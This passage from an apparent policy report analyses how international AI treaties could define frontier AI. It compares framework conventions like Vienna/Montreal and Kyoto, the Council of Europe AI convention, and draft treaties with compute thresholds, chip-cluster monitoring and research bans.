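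A treaty could instead require a review when test results show that the threshold is missing capable models. Suppose it required one as soon as any model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP scored at least 140 on Epoch's capability index. On Epoch's compute estimates, the updated DeepSeek-R1 would have triggered a review in May 2025 with a score of 142, eight months before Kimi K2.5 reached 148. For enforcement, Erben and colleagues similarly propose investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute.

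A test result used to trigger a review does not need to be as reliable as one used to impose duties on a model, because a misleading score leads only to an unnecessary meeting. Developers could delay a review by withholding results or compute figures, so the treaty would also need to let a party or the technical body call one. A review changes nothing unless somebody has the power to act on it, and California's Legislature may soon provide an example of this.

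### What states agree to in advance

The faster a treaty can change its definition, the less each government knows about what it is accepting when it joins. A state might ratify a reporting duty at 10^26 FLOP and find two years later that the threshold had dropped to 10^24, a scale many universities can afford, without its parliament having voted on the new number.

Letting a treaty's parties update a definition after ratification can cause legal as well as political trouble. In 2006 a US appeals court ruled that decisions the Montreal Protocol's parties had made after the United States ratified it, on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide, were not law enforceable in American courts. This was partly because treating them as law would raise constitutional doubts about giving legislative power to an international body. The case did not concern adjustments to the phase-out schedule, but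 opponents of an AI treaty could make the same argument about a threshold set abroad.

Negotiators can reduce the problem by fixing a range in the treaty. If the technical body can move the threshold only between 10^24 and 10^27, each government consents to the whole range when it ratifies, and a threshold outside that range requires an amendment. But the field moves so fast that a range narrow enough to reassure a parliament might last only two or three years.

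An opt-out like MARPOL's protects states' consent better, but it suits AI less well than shipping. Ships from a country that opts out still have to enter foreign ports, but a company there can train a model and use it internally without leaving the country. The states most likely to opt out are those with the leading developers. Weighting objections by computing capacity, as MARPOL weights them by tonnage, would probably give the United States a veto, since it hosts most of the world's known AI computing capacity.

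The stricter the duty, the less control governments are likely to give up over the definition. Many could let a technical body change the threshold for reporting training runs twice a year, because a mistake would mean only some paperwork for their companies. If the threshold triggered a ban on training, the governments with leading developers would probably insist on approving each change themselves. The definition would then be updated most slowly for the strictest duty, where an outdated threshold does the most harm.

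## Framework conventions that leave the definition to later protocols

Revision procedures help only if the parties have a definition to revise. Governments that cannot agree on one can begin with a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims, creates a regular meeting of the parties and often requires reports. Later treaties, called protocols, specify what the parties must control and by how much. Each government decides separately whether to join each protocol.

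*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) notes that a framework convention's duties bind from the start, although they are often as vague as a promise to "take measures". Some conventions are hybrids, such as the 1989 Basel Convention, which regulated shipments of hazardous waste in detail but left liability for damage to a protocol.

### What four conventions deferred

The Vienna Convention of 1985 obliged its parties to take "appropriate measures" against activities that damage the ozone layer. An annex listed chemicals for scientists to study, including CFCs, but the convention limited none of them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 named five CFCs and three halons used in fire extinguishers, and set dates for cutting or capping their production and consumption. A manufacturer could tell from a product's chemical formula whether the protocol covered it.

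The climate convention of 1992 defined greenhouse gases as gases that absorb and re-emit infrared radiation, but left open which of them would count towards a limit and what each country's limit would be. It aimed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but did not specify how much warming was dangerous. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 listed six gases or families of gases and gave each industrialised country a target.

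The World Health Organization's tobacco convention of 2003 deferred much less. It defined tobacco products as those made at least partly from leaf tobacco and meant for smoking, sucking, chewing or snuffing, and it required health warnings to cover at least 30 percent of the main sides of a pack. It left detailed rules against smuggling, including marks that let officials trace each pack, to a protocol adopted in 2012, which is still its only one. A drawback of the early definition is that it excludes pouches of synthetic nicotine, which contain no tobacco leaf.

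The main text of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) does not list weapons. Governments adopted three protocols along with it in 1980, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, on mines and booby-traps, and on incendiary weapons. A state must accept at least two protocols to join. Governments added one on blinding lasers in 1995 and one in 2003 on explosives left behind after a war. They have added none since, and talks on a protocol for cluster munitions failed in 2011.

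| Convention | What it left open | Protocol | Wait from adoption to adoption | Wait from entry into force to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, 1985 | Which chemicals to limit, and by how much | Montreal, 1987 | 2.5 years | 3 months |
| Climate, 1992 | Which gases count, and each country's limit | Kyoto, 1997 | 5.6 years | 11 years |
| Tobacco, 2003 | How to trace and stop smuggled tobacco | Illicit trade, 2012 | 9.5 years | 13.6 years |
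| CCW, 1980 | Weapons beyond the first three groups | Blinding lasers, 1995 | 15 years | 14.7 years |
| CCW, 1980 | The same | Explosive remnants, 2003 | 23 years | 23 years |

The CCW's later protocols took a long time partly because nobody was asking for them in 1980. Still, ozone looks like the exception. Villalobos and Maas point out that the first two protocols to the biodiversity convention took effect ten and twenty-one years after the convention did.

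### Why ozone was quick

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to clear scientific consensus, alternative technologies, and money and technology for developing countries. These conditions explain the later phase-out better than they explain the speed of the first agreement. The fund for developing countries was created in 1990, three years after the protocol was adopted. In September 1987, when countries adopted the protocol, most scientists accepted that CFCs could destroy ozone, but they had not yet established that CFCs were causing the hole over Antarctica. The health effects of tobacco were far better established when the tobacco convention was adopted in 2003, but its protocol took almost four times as long as the Montreal Protocol, so agreed science is a weak explanation for the difference in speed.

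The prospect of substitutes explains the cases better, though most replacements for CFCs were not yet on sale when the Montreal Protocol was adopted in 1987. DuPont, the largest producer, had said it could develop them within about five years if regulation created a market, so it could expect to sell them. Oil and coal companies could not expect to sell replacements for their fuels when the Kyoto Protocol was adopted in 1997. Substitutes have little bearing on the tobacco protocol, which targeted smuggling rather than tobacco itself.

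The number of producers also mattered. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, while every country burns fossil fuels. A few companies also dominate the cigarette market, but that did not lead to a quick protocol, perhaps because smugglers are numerous and hard to find.

Voting rules only partly explain whether and how quickly governments adopt protocols. The tobacco convention lets three-quarters of the parties adopt a protocol if consensus fails, yet the parties took nine and a half years to adopt one. Climate negotiators had no agreed voting rule, so they worked by consensus, and they still produced Kyoto's text in under six years. Under the CCW's consensus rule, governments adopted the laser protocol but failed to agree on one for cluster munitions, which major armies already had in large numbers. Requiring consensus seems to hinder agreement most when a powerful government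 has something to lose.

Much of Kyoto's delay came from its rule on entry into force. The protocol needed ratification by industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which accounted for about 36 percent, refused to ratify. Russia accounted for about 17 of the remaining 64 percent, so the protocol could not take effect until Russia ratified it, which happened in late 2004. As with weighted objections, an entry rule based on AI computing capacity would probably give the United States a veto.

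The best explanation is probably how much the limit would cost the main producers, which depends partly on whether they have a substitute to sell. Frontier AI shares one of ozone's advantages, since few companies train the leading models. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that AI involves more diverse actors than climate change, moves faster, and has more immediate competition. The first claim seems wrong for frontier training, but the other two are more plausible. CFC producers could sell other coolants, but a company told to stop building more capable models has no obvious substitute, because it sells greater capability.

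*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) credits the Montreal Protocol's success partly to its clearly defined scope. The scope was clear because of chemistry as well as diplomacy, since CFC-11 is the same substance today as it was in 1987. A list of the eight most capable AI models would be out of date within months, and AI negotiators who deferred the definition would still face that problem later.

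### The Council of Europe's convention

The first binding international treaty on AI is a framework convention. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. The convention takes its definition of an AI system almost word for word from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The definition covers any machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That includes both a program that ranks applicants for public housing and the most capable model in the world.

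The parties do not have to treat those two systems alike. The convention's text, as the Council of the EU published it, requires measures to be "graduated and differentiated" according to the severity and likelihood of harm. But it sets no compute threshold or capability test to separate frontier models from other models.

The treaty defines AI broadly partly because its purpose is to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and a simple program can wrongly deny someone a benefit as easily as an advanced one can. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study based partly on interviews with people involved in the talks, describes a treaty that regulates activities and their effects instead of the technology. Negotiators also preferred a flexible text that many countries could sign to a more demanding one. Companies asked for a definition in line with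 the OECD's. Their attendance at the main sessions fell considerably once a full draft appeared in July 2023, because they had concluded that the treaty would create few new duties for them, which also made a broad definition easy to accept.

The exceptions matter more for frontier AI than the definition does. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law. Hoxtell reports that the United States had wanted national security included, partly to make it hard for governments with poor human rights records to join, but the European Commission had no mandate to agree. The EU wanted the convention to cover private companies by default, while the United States would accept binding rules only for public authorities and companies acting for them.

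Under the compromise, each party declares how it will deal with other companies. Norway has said it will apply the convention's principles to them, and Ukraine has said it will take "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely on its AI Act, so the Act's compute threshold will help determine which companies face extra duties in Europe, though the treaty sets no such threshold. The convention also leaves out most research on systems that are not yet available for use. In some countries, a private laboratory that trains a powerful model for internal use could therefore fall almost entirely outside the convention.

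The Council of Europe convention had not entered into force by December 2026. It needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, and then a wait of at least three months. On 23 October, its status list showed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified. Even if four more had ratified the next day, the treaty could not have taken effect before February 2027. China has not signed. Schwab and colleagues note that none of the eleven non-member states in the negotiations was from Africa, South or Southeast Asia, or mainland East Asia.

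Frontier models could still get their own protocol. An early draft of the Council of Europe convention mentioned its "framework character" and allowed for further instruments, binding or not, on AI in particular sectors. But a protocol on frontier models would have to reopen the questions about private companies and national security that the negotiators had settled with exceptions.

### Proposals for advanced AI

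The most detailed proposal for a separate convention on advanced AI is *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. The proposed convention would state its aims and principles and create a conference of the parties. The paper suggests leaving most other institutions to protocols so that states can reach agreement quickly. It sketches nine possible protocols, on subjects from sharing AI's benefits to military use, and suggests starting with one on public safety.

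The safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers:

- negligible risk, with no common international rules
- manageable risk, with licences based on common standards
- tolerable risk, where only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system
- unacceptable risk, with a ban until adequate safeguards exist

The proposal defers the definition to this protocol, which would in turn leave two new bodies to decide which models belong in which tier. A political council would set the acceptable levels of risk, and a scientific commission would estimate each kind of system's risk from capability tests, training compute and other evidence.

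If the commission cannot tell whether a new type of model poses a manageable or a tolerable risk, Cass-Beggs and colleagues recommend acting on the most cautious reasonable estimate. The model would then go into the higher tier, and its developer would have to hand the work over to the joint laboratory. Governments with leading companies would probably resist giving a commission that much influence. The proposal's advantage is that its tiers describe levels of risk, which do not go out of date as compute figures do.

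Villalobos and Maas would leave less to later protocols. They propose a hybrid convention that covers AI broadly but immediately sets detailed duties where governments already agree. It would also list the protocols that parties must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and make access to markets or to some of AI's benefits depend on compliance. If governments would not accept a full inspection system, the convention could set up a basic one that the conference of the parties could develop without a new protocol.

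A hybrid framework convention, which includes some immediate prohibitions, can postpone disputes over liability or benefit-sharing, but it must define anything it prohibits from the first day. One proposed prohibition covers highly advanced systems that could plan over longer periods. The leading models of 2026 already carry out long tasks with little supervision, so the first treaty would have to specify how advanced a system must be, and how far ahead it must be able to plan, for the ban to apply. Otherwise, the treaty might ban products that companies now sell.

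### Does deferral only move the dispute?

The legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, whom Villalobos and Maas cite, argues that needing a framework convention is a sign of political stalemate, so negotiators should expect the protocols to be slow and difficult too. The "framework protocol" briefly considered in the autonomous weapons talks came out of such a stalemate. Ministers may also feel that they have dealt with a problem once they have signed a convention, and some governments then treat its vague duties as all they need to do.

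Delay is especially harmful for AI because developers could build several generations of models before any limit applied. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will be about 56 times larger after two and a half years, the time between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol. They will be roughly 8,000 times larger after a delay as long as the one between the climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol.

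Villalobos and Maas answer that a weak treaty may be better than none, because its institutions can fill the gaps over time. They also fear that the alternative is two rival treaties, one among the United States and its allies that imposes light duties on model safety, and one led by China that puts more emphasis on sharing benefits. A broad convention might keep both groups in the same meetings. They add that a detailed agreement made in haste could last for decades, because treaties are difficult to amend. This last argument is weaker if the treaty includes an adjustment procedure like the Montreal Protocol's.

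The climate case partly supports the claim that shared data helps. The convention required parties to prepare inventories of their emissions, which gave the Kyoto negotiators figures to bargain over. The ozone case supports the claim about institutions less well than its reputation suggests. The Vienna Convention took effect in September 1988, a year after governments had adopted the Montreal Protocol, so its conference of the parties cannot have produced the protocol. A resolution that governments passed in Vienna in 1985 moved the talks along. It called for more work on CFCs and aimed at a protocol by 1987, and in the meantime governments held workshops to compare data on CFC use and the cost of controls. The climate parties also set themselves a deadline in 1995, and met it two years later in Kyoto.

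An AI convention would therefore do better to commit its parties to negotiating named protocols by set dates than to hope that its institutions will lead to them. It could start collecting data at once, for example by asking each party to report its companies' largest training runs and the results of dangerous-capability tests. A rough definition of frontier AI would be enough for these reports. Getting the developers' governments to ratify the later protocols would be harder. The United States, for example, never ratified the Kyoto Protocol.

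## Draft AI treaties and the definitions they contain

A framework convention lets governments put off defining frontier AI, but several researchers and campaigners have drafted a clause that defines it. The most complete attempt is the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. Its article on definitions covers twenty terms.

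### The MIRI draft

The draft defines AI as any computer system whose tasks involve thinking, planning, learning or acting, whether in the physical world, among people or online. Scher and colleagues adapted this definition from an American bill to protect AI whistleblowers. They admit it is possibly too broad, since it should not cover spellcheckers or image recognition. They kept it broad because a treaty limited to machine learning might push researchers towards another route to superintelligence. The breadth does little harm where a duty also depends on a compute threshold, since training a spellchecker takes far less than 10^22 FLOP. It matters more for the draft's ban on research, which has no such threshold.

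The draft defines superintelligence as any AI so far above human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft relies on a presumption that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The EU lets companies rebut its presumption, but this draft has no such clause. As a last resort, the draft lets parties sabotage or bomb the hardware of anyone pursuing superintelligence. The nuclear test ban's negotiators allowed for small mistakes, but this draft has no margin for counting errors, which is a real weakness when the consequences are so serious.

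Four numbers do most of the work:

| Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Developers report their code and data before training, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on post-training, which includes any further training of models older than the treaty |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on training |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Owners must keep the chips in a declared, monitored facility |

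Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. They set the training limit at 10^24 FLOP because this is slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, a strong model at the time, and leaves some room for better algorithms. The post-training limit is for models already available to download, which a treaty cannot stop people from running but might stop them from greatly improving. For Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, this limit is about 130 times stricter than the one-third rule in the EU's guidelines.

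The draft does not state whether successive post-training runs count together, so a developer could perhaps follow one run just below 10^22 operations with another and report neither. Its rule for counting individual operations is more precise. Developers count either the total operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so switching to less precise arithmetic cannot lower the figure.

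The treaty's technical body can propose new limits, and its director can impose urgent changes for 30 days. After that, a change remains in force only if the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto, and the other parties have no vote. Scher and colleagues value the veto because it makes it harder to give in to pressure to relax the limits. But either government could also restore an outdated limit by withholding its approval when the 30 days end.

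The technical body can also grant exemptions, for which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives narrow safety and medical purposes as examples.

### Which models developers could not train again

The 10^24 FLOP limit would rule out repeating most of the training runs described so far. PaLM, GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5 and Meta's two larger Llama 3.1 models all used more. GPT-3, from 2020, used 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so a developer could train it again with the inspectors' approval. A developer who trained on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used, could train a model with at most 11 billion active parameters.

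People could still run and distil the existing models. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens, which was enough to distil R1, takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of the amount developers must report. The limits would therefore do little to stop the abilities of today's downloadable models from spreading to smaller ones, but they would make it much harder to train a stronger model to distil from.

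### Why other drafts set higher limits

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which name compute limits. By their reading, the strictest limits in those four range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The highest figure appears in *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, and in Anthony Aguirre's 2025 proposal, detailed in the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human. An older draft outside the comparison, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, started its ban at 10^24 FLOP, as MIRI did, but started regulation at 10^21.

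| Draft | Ban above (FLOP) | Lighter duties above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 |
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | 10^24 | 10^21 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No fixed number | 10^25, as an example |
| *A Narrow Path*, as Koopmanschap and Barten report it | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 | 10^25 |

The third row differs from Koopmanschap and Barten, who list a strict limit of 10^25 for the same proposal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10^25 only as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger "higher scrutiny", and it does not ban anything at that level. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the strict limit they list may reflect what the group had in mind.

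The compute limits differ a thousandfold partly because the proposals have different aims. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before AI can automate AI research. Nobody knows how much compute that takes, so they set their limit below the compute used to train the models of 2025. Aguirre's limit is twice the compute of the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, so it would cap future training runs without forbidding any model that has a published compute figure.

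The drafts also differ in how they account for better algorithms. If compute needs fall tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a capability that now takes 10^27 FLOP would take 10^24 in three years. At the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use, that drop would take a little over six years. Scher and colleagues build a buffer into their initial threshold and also try to stop research into better algorithms. Keep the Future Human starts with a high limit and lets an international agency lower it as algorithms improve, which only works if governments accept the cuts. Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the threshold when a model needs less compute to match an earlier one's performance on a broad set of tests. They don't want such tests as the main trigger, because tests can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for.

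The thresholds are hard to compare because the drafts count different computation. In the earlier example, a company distils a large model into a small one. The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, counts only the computation that adjusts the small model's own parameters, which is 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU also counts the computation used to generate the training text, which brings the total to 4 × 10^24. Aguirre's Keep the Future Human adds the training of the large model as well, which brings it to about 5 × 10^26. The small model is over MIRI's limit and under Aguirre's, but Aguirre's method puts it much closer to his limit than MIRI's method would.

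Aguirre also caps a system's running speed at 10^20 operations per second. Koopmanschap and Barten list a stricter limit of 10^19 for *A Narrow Path*. Below Aguirre's two caps, *Keep the Future Human* sorts AI qualitatively, by whether it is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in all three needs government approval before training, which raises the same timing problem as capability tests.

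### Lower limits mean smaller buildings to find

An inspector looking for secret training has to find the chips, and the lower a treaty's compute limit, the fewer chips it takes to exceed it. Under the assumptions of Scher and colleagues (8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization), one H100 performs about 8.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. Dividing each limit by this figure gives the size, in H100s, of a facility that could reach it in that time. The last column draws on Koopmanschap and Barten.

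| Limit (FLOP) | H100s needed | Approximate power | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 120 | 0.12 megawatts | About the size of a shipping container, with ordinary air conditioning |
| 10^25 | 1,200 | 1.2 megawatts | Cooling equipment like a hotel's or a hospital's |
| 10^26 | 12,000 | 12 megawatts | Large cooling plant, unusual for so small a building |
| 10^27 | 120,000 | 120 megawatts | Difficult to conceal even on purpose |

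A developer who could wait a year would need only about a quarter as many chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit for reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. The figure comes from a single public analysis, in which a classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all those below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure applies only to data centres that nobody is hiding. Where there is concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

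Satellites alone could therefore support a limit of around 10^26, but not one close to 10^24. For the lower limit, governments would need sales records, whistleblowers and inspections. Scher and colleagues think finding clusters of 10,000 chips is probably fairly easy, are unsure about 1,000, and expect it to become quite difficult below 100. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million AI chips may be unaccounted for worldwide, and about 120 would be enough to exceed a 10^24 limit in 100 days.

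The MIRI draft needs to define a chip cluster as well as a training run. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own that many. Sixteen chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The definition also covers clusters with more combined memory than sixteen H100s, and chips in different places that work together, to make it harder to split a large run among small sites.

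If the parties lower the ban's computation limit, they also have to lower the number of chips that triggers monitoring. If better algorithms forced them to lower the limit to 10^23 operations, sixteen chips could reach it in about ten weeks. To keep the two-year delay, the treaty would have to monitor anyone with more than one or two chips. Meters built into the chips could eventually count operations directly, but Ansari cites an estimate of up to four years to develop them and four more to deploy them widely.

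### Would governments accept limits this low?

The obvious objection is that no government with a leading AI industry would sign. The 10^22 threshold may be as hard for governments to accept as the ban, which gets most of the attention. A run of that size costs about $7,000 at the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024. A university group spending that much would need permission from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both of whom would have to be physically present.

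Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, but they expect it to appear if leaders come to believe that the risk of extinction is even 10 percent. They also point out that arms treaties have set limits below what countries already had. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, countries scrapped dozens of capital ships, and under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union had to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. The naval comparison is imperfect because navies could still build replacement battleships of up to 35,000 tons, while AI developers could not train replacements for the models they now sell.

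Scher and colleagues argue against starting with a higher limit and tightening it later, because nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous model, and governments could overshoot. Once such a model exists, a treaty has to control its use as well as further training, which takes more intrusive inspections. This is a good argument for a margin of safety, but it does not establish that the limit should be as low as 10^24, and they describe their numbers as guesses that need further study.

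More practically, they propose introducing the duties in stages. The United States and China would first share information, then notify each other of training runs above an agreed size, and only later accept a ban. Governments would get practice at counting compute while a bad threshold could still do little harm. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) likewise proposes a conditional treaty, under which developers would have to meet requirements above a compute threshold.

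### Defining forbidden research

A compute limit loses its effect if researchers keep finding ways to do more with less compute. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification. The ban would cover research on training across scattered sites, more efficient AI chips, and improvements to general-purpose AI training that would "significantly increase" capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the compute required. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal unless it advanced general abilities.

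No numerical threshold defines "significantly" or "dramatically," and researchers often cannot tell beforehand how widely a method will apply. In 2017, "Attention Is All You Need" presented the transformer mainly as a better way to translate between languages, which might have looked like a permitted application, but the transformer now underlies nearly every leading model.

The draft gives these decisions to a division of the technical body. The division would sort restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work they must prevent, answer researchers' questions, and redraw the boundary as the field changed. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, unless a commission released it. American courts never settled whether the government can apply that rule to private citizens.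 In 1979, the government dropped the best-known case, against a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb.

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They defend doing so here because, they argue, steady progress would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous, and a sudden breakthrough or a completely different approach to AI could do so with little warning. They think enforcement is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Those small numbers would help governments decide whom to interview, but would not help researchers determine whether a planned experiment is legal.

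The draft has a clearer rule for training runs above 10^22 FLOP, which may use only techniques on an approved list. The chemical schedules work the opposite way, because substances left off them face lighter checks. A developer can consult the approved list before spending money, although someone still has to decide whether a modified technique counts as the original. Only the vaguely worded ban would apply to smaller experiments, which can still be informative. Gundlach's comparisons of the transformer with an older design used at most 10^18 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the threshold.
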